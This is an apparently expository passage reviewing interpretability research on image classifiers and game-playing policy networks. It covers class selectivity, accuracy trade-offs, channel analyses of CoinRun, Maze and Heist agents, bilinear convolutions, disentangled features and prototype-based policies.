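Reducing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Increasing selectivity, even slightly, significantly lowered accuracy on every network and dataset they tested.

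The penalty changed what the layers represented, rather than only moving class selectivity away from the channel axes, as a rotation does when it spreads wheel and fur over two channels. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of channels, and even these were less selective in networks trained with the penalty. They also compared layers using a measure that doesn't depend on the axes. By this measure, ordinary networks differed more from penalised networks than penalised networks did from each other.

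These results suggest that tying filters to classes will usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Consistent with this, class-specific filters lowered accuracy by 1.92 points on ImageNet. They raised it by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10, but that is only 23 of the 10,000 test images, and two equally good networks could easily differ by that much. Liang and colleagues also changed only the last convolutional layer and made its filters only moderately more specific, which is a milder intervention than penalizing every layer. However, Leavitt and Morcos found similar results when they restricted their own term to the first or last three layers.

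A channel that detects a single feature can have a lower class selectivity index than one that mixes unrelated things, because several classes can share a feature. Suppose a channel detects fur in CIFAR-10, averaging 6 for each of cats, deer, dogs and horses and 0 for the other six classes. Then μ_rest, the mean over the nine classes other than the highest, is 18/9 = 2, and the index is only 0.5. A channel that responds to two unrelated classes, averaging 6 for both frogs and trucks and 0 for the other eight, has a μ_rest of 6/9 ≈ 0.67 and an index of 0.8.

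Penalising class selectivity could therefore leave a channel that detects only fur partly intact, and rewarding it could favour the frog-and-truck channel. The experiments did not measure how well people understood the channels or how consistently the channels responded to parts or textures. They are good evidence against forcing channels to respond to one class, but they do not show that accuracy must fall when each channel has one meaning that several classes can share.

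### Whether a trade-off is necessary

Rudin argues that an accurate network does not have to be opaque. A limited set of training data usually allows many different models with nearly the same error. If L(f) is the error of model f and L* is the lowest error of any model in the family under consideration, these models form the set

{f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where ε is a small tolerance. This is called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, Rudin reasons, it often contains at least one interpretable model.

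Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data whose columns already have a meaning. A short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in American courts. She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy in practice, because people who understand a model can find and correct errors in the data. An ordinary accuracy test can't measure this benefit because it compares the models before anyone has made those corrections.

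The rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues showed that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how readable their channels are, which supports part of Rudin's argument in the case of images. But the experiment made a network less readable without reducing its accuracy, while Rudin's argument requires a more readable network of equal accuracy.

Whether such a network exists is an empirical question. A large set of accurate models may contain no interpretable ones, and training may not find an interpretable one even if it exists. Both problems are more serious for images than for tabular data. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a single pixel value gives almost no information about whether the image shows a dog. An image classifier has to learn features before it can apply a simple rule to them, so a short final rule does not make the whole network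 interpretable.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the size of the network. Suppose a layer has two channels and each image contains a wheel, fur, leaves or nothing. If the layer stores the three features as directions 120 degrees apart, the next layer can identify all four kinds of image. If each channel may carry only one feature, the layer can represent wheels and fur, but images of leaves and empty images both give (0, 0). A classifier that labels both "nothing" is right only 75% of the time when the four kinds are equally common. Adding a third channel brings accuracy back to 100%.

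In this example, making features interpretable lowers accuracy only if the layer's size is fixed. This largely reconciles Rudin with Elhage and colleagues, who expect a large loss from removing superposition in a network of fixed size. Interpretable features may therefore require more computation instead of lowering accuracy, although nobody knows how many channels a real classifier would need.

In the first table, some interpretable networks matched or exceeded the accuracy of their ordinary counterparts, so interpretability does not always reduce accuracy. But most of these networks made only one layer or the final calculation interpretable, so their results do not show that a fully interpretable image classifier could be as accurate as an ordinary one.

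### What makes comparisons unfair

Most of the networks in these comparisons did not learn all their features under the interpretability constraint. Zhang and colleagues took the lower layers of both the ordinary and the interpretable networks from a classifier already trained on ImageNet. This treats the two networks equally, but it does not show how accurate the interpretable CNN would be if it were trained only on the smaller animal datasets.

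The compositional CNN also had the advantage of more training than the network it was compared with, because it started with all the weights of an ordinary network already trained on the same task. A fair test would continue training the ordinary network for just as long.

Sometimes the baseline and the interpretable network's accuracy come from different experiments. For an ordinary VGG-16 on the VOC animals, the study of the compositional CNN lists accuracies of 98.66% and 89.71%, which Zhang and colleagues had published three years earlier. But its own version of VGG-16 included batch normalisation, which the earlier one lacked. On the CUB birds, it lists 99.86% for the ordinary VGG-16, compared with 98.91% in the earlier study, but repeats the earlier 96.51% for the interpretable CNN. This makes the interpretable CNN look 3.35 points worse than the ordinary network, when the original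 difference was 2.40 points.

The loss in accuracy can also depend on the architecture. The study of the compositional CNN includes an interpretable CNN based on ResNet-18, a kind of network that Zhang and colleagues had not tested. On the VOC animals with one category, its accuracy was 93.30%, which is 4.47 points below the 97.77% of the ordinary ResNet-18. With DenseNet-121, the loss was 1.74 points.

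Cropping makes the task easier because the network does not have to find a small animal in a large scene. Zhang and colleagues cropped each target animal using hand-drawn boxes, and the ProtoPNet figures in the table also come from cropped birds. The interpretable CNN benefits in particular because its loss assumes that each image contains one object.

Ensembles can hide how much accuracy a single interpretable network loses. "This Looks Like That", which introduced ProtoPNet, reports that adding up the scores of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%, higher than any single ordinary network in the paper. The proper comparison would be with an ensemble of ordinary networks. Combining networks also makes the explanation longer, since three ProtoPNets with 2,000 prototypes each have 6,000 in total.

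Researchers may also spend more effort tuning their own method than the baseline. The compositional CNN, for instance, used a different weight for its filter loss in VGG-16 than in the other networks. Small datasets make this problem worse, because it is easier to find a setting that does well by chance on a few test images. Most of the studies in the table are more vulnerable to chance results than the study by Leavitt and Morcos, who trained 20 networks for each setting.

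### Labels, computation and flexibility

Even when two networks are equally accurate, one can need much more labeling than the other. A concept bottleneck needs concept labels as well as class labels, and the CUB dataset contains about 3.7 million concept labels. The other methods in the first table need only class labels.

The additional computation is sometimes small. The interpretable CNN adds a layer to VGG-16 with 512 filters, each covering three by three positions in 512 channels. Applying them at 14 by 14 positions takes about 460 million multiplications per image. Li and colleagues put the total for an ordinary VGG-16 at 15.48 billion operations, so the extra layer adds about 3%. Their own method skips inactive filters, and on a standard processor the decoupled VGG-16 ran 2.44 times as fast as the original.

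The extra training can be a bigger drawback. Class-specific filters add no computation after training, but each pass through the gated path lengthens training. Converting a network to B-cos form also requires further training.

A method's accuracy on a chosen task also doesn't show which other tasks it can handle. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretable CNN would be less accurate with many categories unless its layers were much wider. They tested it on at most 30 categories, so they did not measure how much accuracy it would lose, or how many filters it would need, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

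## What the filters of ordinary game-playing networks show

The accuracy comparisons all involve networks that classify photographs. Researchers have also examined the channels of networks that learned to play simple video games from images. Their training did not push any filter towards a single meaning, so any readable channels are a by-product of learning to play.

### Procgen and the IMPALA network

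Most of this research uses Procgen, a set of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In every game, the network receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. A program generates each level at random, including its layout and the positions of its objects. The games include:

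- CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end, avoiding saws, enemies and chasms.
- Maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese.
- Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys to open locks of the same colours and reach a gem.

Random levels make it harder for a network to succeed by memorising. Cobbe and colleagues found that networks trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

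Their standard network comes from Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), who designed it for *IMPALA*, a system that trains one network on many computers at once. It has three blocks. Each block starts with a convolutional layer and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Two residual units follow, each adding the output of two convolutional layers to its input. The network has 15 convolutional layers in total. According to *Impoola* (2025), the standard version has 16 channels in the first block and 32 in each of the others. Fully connected layers then produce the action probabilities and the value function.

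A smaller, older network almost completely failed to learn the Procgen games. The IMPALA design is still used. For example, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) trained it on eight of these games.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers analyzed a network that had learned to play an earlier version of CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes that version, in which the only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, and touching an obstacle kills the character. The value function therefore estimates the probability of reaching the coin, with a small deduction for delay. Two squares in the top left corner of the image show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, so the network can work from a single frame.

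The researchers simplified the IMPALA design to make the network easier to interpret. They removed the residual connections, so all information passes through every layer. They also replaced max pooling with a smoother version that uses every value in the window, and moved some of the calculation from convolutional to fully connected layers. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to help most. With more layers, the object detectors were spread over several of them and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

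In the smaller network, the readable features were concentrated in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Each value in that layer can depend on a region of 24 by 24 pixels, which is large enough to contain a single object but covers only about a seventh of the image.

To find out which of these channels affected the value function, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. If a is the list of activations in the layer and F(a) is the value that the later layers calculate from it, the contribution of activation i is

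aᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ at αa) dα

The program scales all the activations up from zero to their actual size and averages how strongly F depends on each one along the way. Suppose F is the product of a coin activation of 2 and a clear-path activation of 3, or 6. At full size, the slopes of F with respect to the two activations are 3 and 2. Multiplying each slope by its activation would attribute 6 to the coin and 6 to the path, for a total of 12, twice the actual value. The average slopes are 1.5 and 1, and multiplying by those attributes 3 to each. The contributions always add up to F(a) − F(0).

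This produces 32 contributions for every position in every frame. Since contributions can be negative, the researchers first separated the positive and negative parts. They then reduced the contributions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table M as the product WH of two smaller tables without negative entries. Each row of H is a direction in the layer, and W gives the amount of each direction at each position.

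Most of the resulting directions lay close to a single channel, and image patches with strong responses suggested names for them, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". These detectors also explained some errors. For example, the estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector.

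The coin detector also responded to the speed display when the left square was white, which means the character is running right at full speed. Later layers can still tell the two apart by position, because coins never appear in the left half of the image. A channel can therefore respond to two unrelated features and seldom cause confusion.

The other layers were much harder to interpret. The early ones seemed to detect memorised arrangements of colours, and the later ones seemed to detect mixed combinations of objects. Synthetic images worked about as well for the first layer as for a photograph classifier, but for later layers the researchers obtained only shapeless clouds of colour, whatever variation of the method they tried.

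### Removing the buzzsaw detector

The researchers tested their labels by editing the network's weights. If v is the direction of a detector and w is the list of weights that one filter in the next layer applies to the 32 channels at one position, the edit replaces w with

w − v(v · w)/|v|²

For two channels, with direction v = (1, 0) and weights w = (3, 2), the edited weights are (0, 2), so the first channel no longer has any effect. Most of the directions were close to single channels, so the edit was almost the same as disconnecting one channel.

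The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, by the cause of the failure. Each version played 10,000 levels.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
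| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw detector made failures at buzzsaws more than 30 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. This is stronger evidence for a label than an overlap score or a prediction task, because it measures the feature's effect on the network's behaviour.

It also shows that the label did not fully explain how the network avoids buzzsaws. If the network could detect them only through this detector, the edited network should have failed as often as the original did with invisible buzzsaws. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Further edits raised this to about 50% before they damaged other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had not found.

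The second edit was less precise, since failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, so the character may run into one that has just turned round.

### Whether varied levels produce readable features

CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the readable features detected objects. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the early and late layers were hard to read. The researchers therefore proposed that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level. They called this the diversity hypothesis. Without variety, a network can succeed by memorising and gains nothing from general features. They regard the "if" half as only a strong tendency, because a feature must also be useful for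 the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, two networks for each. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, then judged whether each of eight features per network consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. The first two figures in each row below are averages.

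| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels. In the network trained on only 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. The features that produced this rise responded to irrelevant background objects.

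The overall trend is clear, but the individual ratings are unreliable. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers describe the ratings as subjective and call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the smoothness of the value function, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the result.

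The second criterion also favours networks that do well on new levels. A feature that reliably detected one background object would have a single meaning but fail this criterion, because backgrounds should not affect the value. The test is therefore better evidence that sensible features accompany success on new levels than that variety gives each channel one meaning. The test also changed only the number of levels. When the researchers added visual variety by generating new pictures for the objects, the synthetic images stayed unreadable.

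### A coin detector in a network that ignores coins

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and others placed the coin at random in new levels and found that networks trained on the ordinary game usually ran past it to the end of the level. They also tested the published CoinRun network, and that network did the same even though it has a readable coin detector.

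In the original analysis, coins had raised the value function, but on the changed levels the same method generally showed no positive contribution from the coin. Some features there responded both to coins and to buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one run that the researchers plotted, the value rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did.

The CoinRun researchers had described how this kind of ambiguity can arise. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, and its estimates on ordinary levels would be the same. A contribution measured on those levels can't be used to predict what the network will do when the two objects are apart. The measurement also concerns the value function, not the policy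 that chooses the actions.

### Channels that track the cheese

Langosco and others also trained networks on mazes in which the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which has the full IMPALA design with four times as many channels. When the network was given new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse it controlled sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner. This failure, in which a network competently pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

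The mouse's choice was partly predictable. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which should not matter to a mouse that has to follow the corridors.

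A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 values. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, the positive values in eleven of these channels moved with it.

To test whether these channels mainly carry the cheese's location, they replaced the eleven maps with maps recorded in other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

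A second comparison supports this less strongly. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters for the first group and not for the second. But 70% of the effect of replacing the cheese channels remained when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels must also carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicted.

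In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined earlier layers of the same network. In the first layer, they saw responses to walls, paths and corners, but none specific to the mouse or the cheese. In the convolutional layer at the start of the second block, they found some channels that responded near the mouse, but none that responded only at the cheese. The cheese channels come slightly later in the same block, so the network may form them there, although both studies identified channels by eye.

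Trim and Grayston also made heat maps of the pixels that influenced the chosen move. In one maze, the map highlighted the area around the cheese, but the network's most likely move led away from it. As with the husky and the flute, knowing which part of an image matters does not show how the network uses it.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then changed the activations directly. They chose a square and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55, one of the cheese channels, to 5.5. The mouse often went towards that square, even though they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

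They scored each target with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path to it:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they changed channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels. These scores describe a typical single step. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow the whole path without a detour only 2.6% of the time.

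Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the mouse more effectively than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that they did not find. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach, so the edits did not override the network's tendency to head for the corner.

In an earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same team reported that setting channel 55 to zero reduced cheese-seeking only slightly. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. Channels that appear to detect the same thing can therefore affect later layers differently.

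The team also recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese and subtracted the difference during play. The mouse then ignored the cheese most of the time, but adding the difference had little effect. Subtracting the same difference in another maze worked only if the cheese was in nearly the same place, as expected if the subtraction removes a signal of cheese at one location. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) later studied cheese tracking in a network with a different kind of layer.

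### Where the mouse takes the wrong turn

In a follow-up analysis of the same maze network, a researcher looked for the source of the wrong turns in the last convolutional layer. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The values of channel 121 differed greatly between the two mazes. When the researcher rotated them, the channel's values summed to more than 35 if the way to the cheese was up and to less than 11 otherwise.

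In random mazes with the cheese in its training area, a total above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the channel often reached the same level when the way to the corner was up but the way to the cheese was not. The mouse still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 behaved the same way for "right".

To test whether channel 121 caused the wrong turns, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. The channel therefore pushes the mouse upwards. But setting 16 important channels to zero in one test maze did not stop the mouse from choosing the cheese, so the decision does not depend on these channels alone.

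The label "the way to the cheese is up" would have been accurate for channel 121 on every training maze. "Go up" describes the channel's effect in both kinds of maze, but does not explain why the channel responds to the route to the corner. Other channels in the layer had mixed effects even in the first comparison. For instance, channel 21 had high activation when the way to the cheese was down or left.

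### Shared channels in Heist

The maze has only one object to collect, but in the game Heist the player has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching the gem. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined a network that plays Heist. The network is a reduced IMPALA with five convolutional layers, based on the network in the CoinRun study. It trained on an unlimited supply of levels and reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

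In the first experiment, the player walked through a T-shaped maze while the researcher swapped the object at the end of one arm. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, which is evidence against each target having its own channels. As the player moved, these averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in the last two convolutional layers.

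The researcher then put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze without locks. With its activations unchanged, the player went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The player could still find its way, but the direction of the change was hard to predict. In an earlier layer, a positive shift of 0.3 sent the player to the red key in 75% of runs.

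In maps of single channels before ReLU, strongly negative values covered the parts of the maze that the player still had to visit, and these values moved towards zero as the player collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 near the end. A value near zero may therefore mark a region as finished.

When the activations in three of the cross's arms were set to zero, the player always went to the fourth arm, although nothing blocked the others, which supports this interpretation. This also happened when the objects changed places, so the effect depended on the region, not the object in it. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. Zero is within the normal range of the network's activations, so this is better evidence than adding a constant to a whole layer.

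The thesis also used linear probes to test which layers identify the current target. The probes were 20% accurate in the first convolutional layer and 99.3% accurate in a later one, and accuracy then fell through the fully connected layers. The 20% figure is puzzling because some single channels in the same layer identified particular keys with over 90% accuracy. A probe on the whole layer can use all those channels, so either the tasks differed or the probe had not learned properly. If the single-channel figures are right, the network has specialised object detectors in its early layers and merges them in later ones.

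### What the sparse autoencoders found

The shared channels could be polysemantic, in which case a sparse autoencoder might separate them into one feature per target. The thesis describes five autoencoders trained on each of the last two convolutional layers, with four times as many features as channels. When their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the network performed at 102% of its original level for the earlier layer and 99.6% for the last one. However, no target had features of its own, and changing a single feature could still send the player to several different objects, depending on the value it was set to.

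The thesis takes this as confirmation that the network reuses its channels. The evidence is weaker than the reconstruction figures suggest. An autoencoder could reproduce 32 channels exactly by copying them, with one feature for each channel's positive values and one for its negative values. That would use only 64 of the 128 available features and reveal nothing new. Most of the changes that redirected the player were also far larger than anything that occurs in normal play.

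Sparse autoencoders are also poorly suited to finding information that a network stores in levels. Suppose a channel is 2 for a blue key, 4 for a green key and 6 for a red key. Later layers can detect the green key alone by calculating

ReLU(a − 2) − 2 · ReLU(a − 4) + ReLU(a − 6)

which is 2 when a is 4 and zero for the other two keys. But all three values lie along one direction. A sparse autoencoder can describe them as 2, 4 and 6 units of a single feature, and dividing that feature into three would not reduce its penalty. It would therefore miss three meanings that the later layers can tell apart.

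### What counts as one meaning

A channel that responds to several kinds of object can still have a single meaning. A channel that responds to both keys and gems, for example, may represent "still to be visited", but a test that labels each object separately would make it look polysemantic. The maze network's eleven channels are also ambiguous, because cheese was the only object to collect, so a channel for cheese would look the same as a channel for anything worth collecting.

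The thesis suggests that a network may develop dedicated channels when it has one goal and shared channels when it has several. The two networks also differ in depth, width and training levels, so comparing them cannot show that the number of goals causes the difference in channels. Having several possible targets also does not always lead to shared channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, has separate channels for each direction in which the player or a box will move.

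Most of the Heist results also come from a single version of the network, out of 60 that the researcher saved during training. The pattern of negative regions appeared in other versions too, but the roles of individual channels changed. A channel's label may therefore become wrong if the network continues to train.

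## Policy networks built to be readable

In the maze and CoinRun networks, readable features appeared by chance and only in some layers. Other researchers have designed policy networks so that at least one part is readable. They could not copy the methods used for image classifiers without changes.

### Why image methods do not transfer directly

Class-specific filters and the interpretable CNN both tie filters to classes, but reinforcement learning has no class labels. The chosen action could replace the class label, but not very well, because the same action can be right in scenes that look very different. For example, a car should brake before both a sharp bend and an obstacle, so a "brake" filter would have to respond to both. *ProtoX*, a method that explains a trained agent through typical situations, addresses this by comparing states by scenario as well as by appearance.

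The training images also change as the agent learns. A classifier trains on a fixed set of photographs, whereas the images a policy network trains on depend on how it plays. If a CoinRun character always dies at the first saw, no image of the coin reaches the network. A filter or prototype that suits the early images may not suit the later ones.

For a policy, an object's position and motion matter as much as its identity. Like a BagNet, ProtoPNet ignores where in the image a match occurs, so it would give an enemy on the left the same score as one on the right. A single frame also doesn't show whether a ball is approaching or moving away.

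### Bilinear convolution

Oozeer and colleagues avoided the need for labels by changing the layer itself. They replaced the ReLU with a multiplication. Each output channel has two filters, u and v, and its value is the product of their responses to the same image patch:

output = (u · x)(v · x)

Here x is the list of all the values in the patch. With n input channels and filters K positions wide, it has nK² entries. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of terms uᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ, which we can write as a quadratic form:

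output = xᵀBx, where B = ½(uvᵀ + vuᵀ)

Averaging uvᵀ with its transpose makes B symmetric without changing the output, because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … of length 1 and real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, so

output = Σₖ λₖ(fₖ · x)²

Each eigenvector has the same shape as a filter, so Oozeer and colleagues call it an eigenfilter. Its eigenvalue determines how strongly the eigenfilter's squared response raises or lowers the output. The calculation uses only the weights and needs no example images.

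Suppose a patch has two values, and the filters are u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2). Then B has 2 on the diagonal and 2.5 elsewhere. Its eigenfilters are (0.71, 0.71), with a weight of 4.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with a weight of −0.5. For the input (3, 1), the two filters give 7 and 5, so the output is 7 × 5 = 35. The squared responses of the eigenfilters are 8 and 2, and 4.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 is also 35. The unit therefore responds to the sum of the two values and subtracts a little when they differ. It gives the same output for (−3, −1), because squaring removes the sign.

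With a ReLU, the effect of a weight depends on whether the unit is active, so no such formula holds for every input. But the bilinear formula covers only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row produce fourth-degree terms, and the network also uses max pooling, which the decomposition does not cover.

### Eigenfilters in a maze network

Oozeer and colleagues built a bilinear version of a simplified IMPALA network and trained it and the original on four Procgen games (Maze, Heist, Plunder and DodgeBall) at the easy setting. The bilinear version performed about as well as the original, and sometimes better. It generally learned faster, although its value function explained less of the variation in reward.

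To find out how the maze network detects cheese, researchers trained linear probes on 2,000 mazes with cheese at the same square and 2,000 without cheese. They split a probe's weights into patterns across the channels and decomposed the preceding bilinear layer in the direction of the strongest pattern. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded to many parts of the maze, but most of all to the cheese. The strongest negative one subtracted the response to the other parts, so together the two filters detected the cheese.

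This accounts for only part of the probe. Its strongest pattern explained 30% of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 patterns to explain 90%. The probes' F1 score, which counts both missed cheese and false alarms, was above 99% on the output of every residual block but between 0% and 69% on the output of the bilinear convolutions alone. Most of the information about the cheese's position therefore probably reached the probes through the skip connections, which bypass the layers the researchers decomposed.

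They also removed eigenfilters and let the network play 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps each. Without the last bilinear convolution, the mouse still solved the mazes but took more steps. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel restored full performance, both in that layer and when the researchers pruned all the convolutional layers at once. This result follows from the algebra. B is built from only two filters, so it has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

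λ = ½(u · v ± |u||v|)

In the example, these are ½(4 ± 5), or 4.5 and −0.5. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel therefore removes nothing.

The result for one eigenfilter per channel is unclear because the text uses k = 1 for both an agent that fails and one that solves the maze slowly. The failing agent had lost all its convolutions, so its correct label is probably k = 0.

A test on the final fully connected layer is more informative. Each action there depends on many bilinear units, so it can have many nonzero eigenvalues, and the researchers found that it did. Yet keeping only the largest eigenvector for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%. The decision may depend on a few directions in that layer, although solving small mazes is a forgiving test and the researchers studied only one architecture. They also found that the images that most strongly activated an eigenvector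 seldom revealed what it represented. Bilinear layers make a layer's arithmetic readable, but people still need a probe or some other method to interpret the eigenfilters.

### Disentangled features for changed surroundings

In *DARLA*, Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) gave an agent the latent variables of a β-VAE instead of features learned from reward. They expected the policy to cope better with new combinations of object type and room colour if it received the two as separate inputs.

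The researchers first collected images with a simple policy that ignored rewards, and trained the β-VAE on these images. They then froze its encoder and trained a second policy on the latent variables. They tested this policy in changed surroundings without further training.

One experiment used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. The agent gained a point for collecting a can or a balloon and lost one for a hat or a cake. Cans and hats appeared only in green rooms during policy training, then in pink rooms during testing. In another task, a robot arm had to reach for an object. The policy was trained in simulation and then tested with new camera angles and object colours, or on a real arm.

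Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 2.7 times in the changed surroundings, across tasks and learning algorithms. The disentangled encoder did better than an entangled β-VAE trained on the same images in most of their comparisons, so extra data cannot explain the advantage. In DeepMind Lab, agents with more disentangled features also transferred better. The correlation was 0.6, which leaves about 64% of the variation unexplained, and it was measured with only one learning algorithm.

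The encoder had an easier test than the policy. Its training images showed every kind of object in every kind of room, so it had already processed hats and cans in pink rooms. Higgins and colleagues included all the combinations because the encoder might otherwise have treated an object and its usual room as one factor. A designer who can do this already knows which factors should be separate. Locatello and colleagues proved that this kind of outside knowledge is necessary.

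A high β can also make the β-VAE leave out small objects, which may be what the agent needs most. An object that covers 20 pixels of a 64-by-64 image takes up about 0.5% of it, so omitting it barely increases the reconstruction error. In DeepMind Lab, the β-VAE lost the objects at the values of β that separated the factors. The researchers fixed this by measuring the reconstruction error on the features of another trained network instead of on pixels. The information kept in the latent variables then depends on that network, which is itself opaque.

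Letting policy training also adjust the encoder made transfer much worse in every task when the learning algorithm was A3C. With DQN, the agent with the adjusted encoder did very well, and Higgins and colleagues did not explain the difference.

The latent variables are the readable part of this design. The researchers checked them by changing one at a time and looking at the decoded image, but did not test them on other people. The convolutional encoder that computes the variables and the network that turns them into actions both remain opaque.

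### Prototypes around a trained policy

In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) build the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net) by keeping a trained policy's encoder and replacing its last layer with a readable one. People choose example states for each action, such as an image of a bend for "turn left". The new layer compares the current state's features with those of the examples, using ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the similarities to its examples, with weights that the designer sets by hand.

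Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of examples. They run the trained policy, record the features and action at each step, and use the action as a class label. A small network then learns to place states with the same action close together while preserving the local shape of the data. It also learns one central point per action, and the recorded state nearest to that point becomes the prototype for that action. Because this happens after policy training, it avoids the problem of images changing as the agent learns.

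Two of their six tasks use images. The table shows the average rewards, where higher is better.

| Last layer | Car Racing | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 219.56 | 12.07 |
| PW-Net, examples chosen by people | 220.72 | 10.72 |
| Examples chosen automatically | 220.91 | 14.96 |
| Prototypes learned together with the actions | −10.23 | 8.64 |
| Cluster centres as prototypes | −1.56 | −19.47 |

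The policy loses little or no reward with a good set of examples, but a bad set ruins it. The ranking of the two best methods is less certain because Vamshi and Yang copied PW-Net's scores on these two tasks from the earlier study but measured the original policies again.

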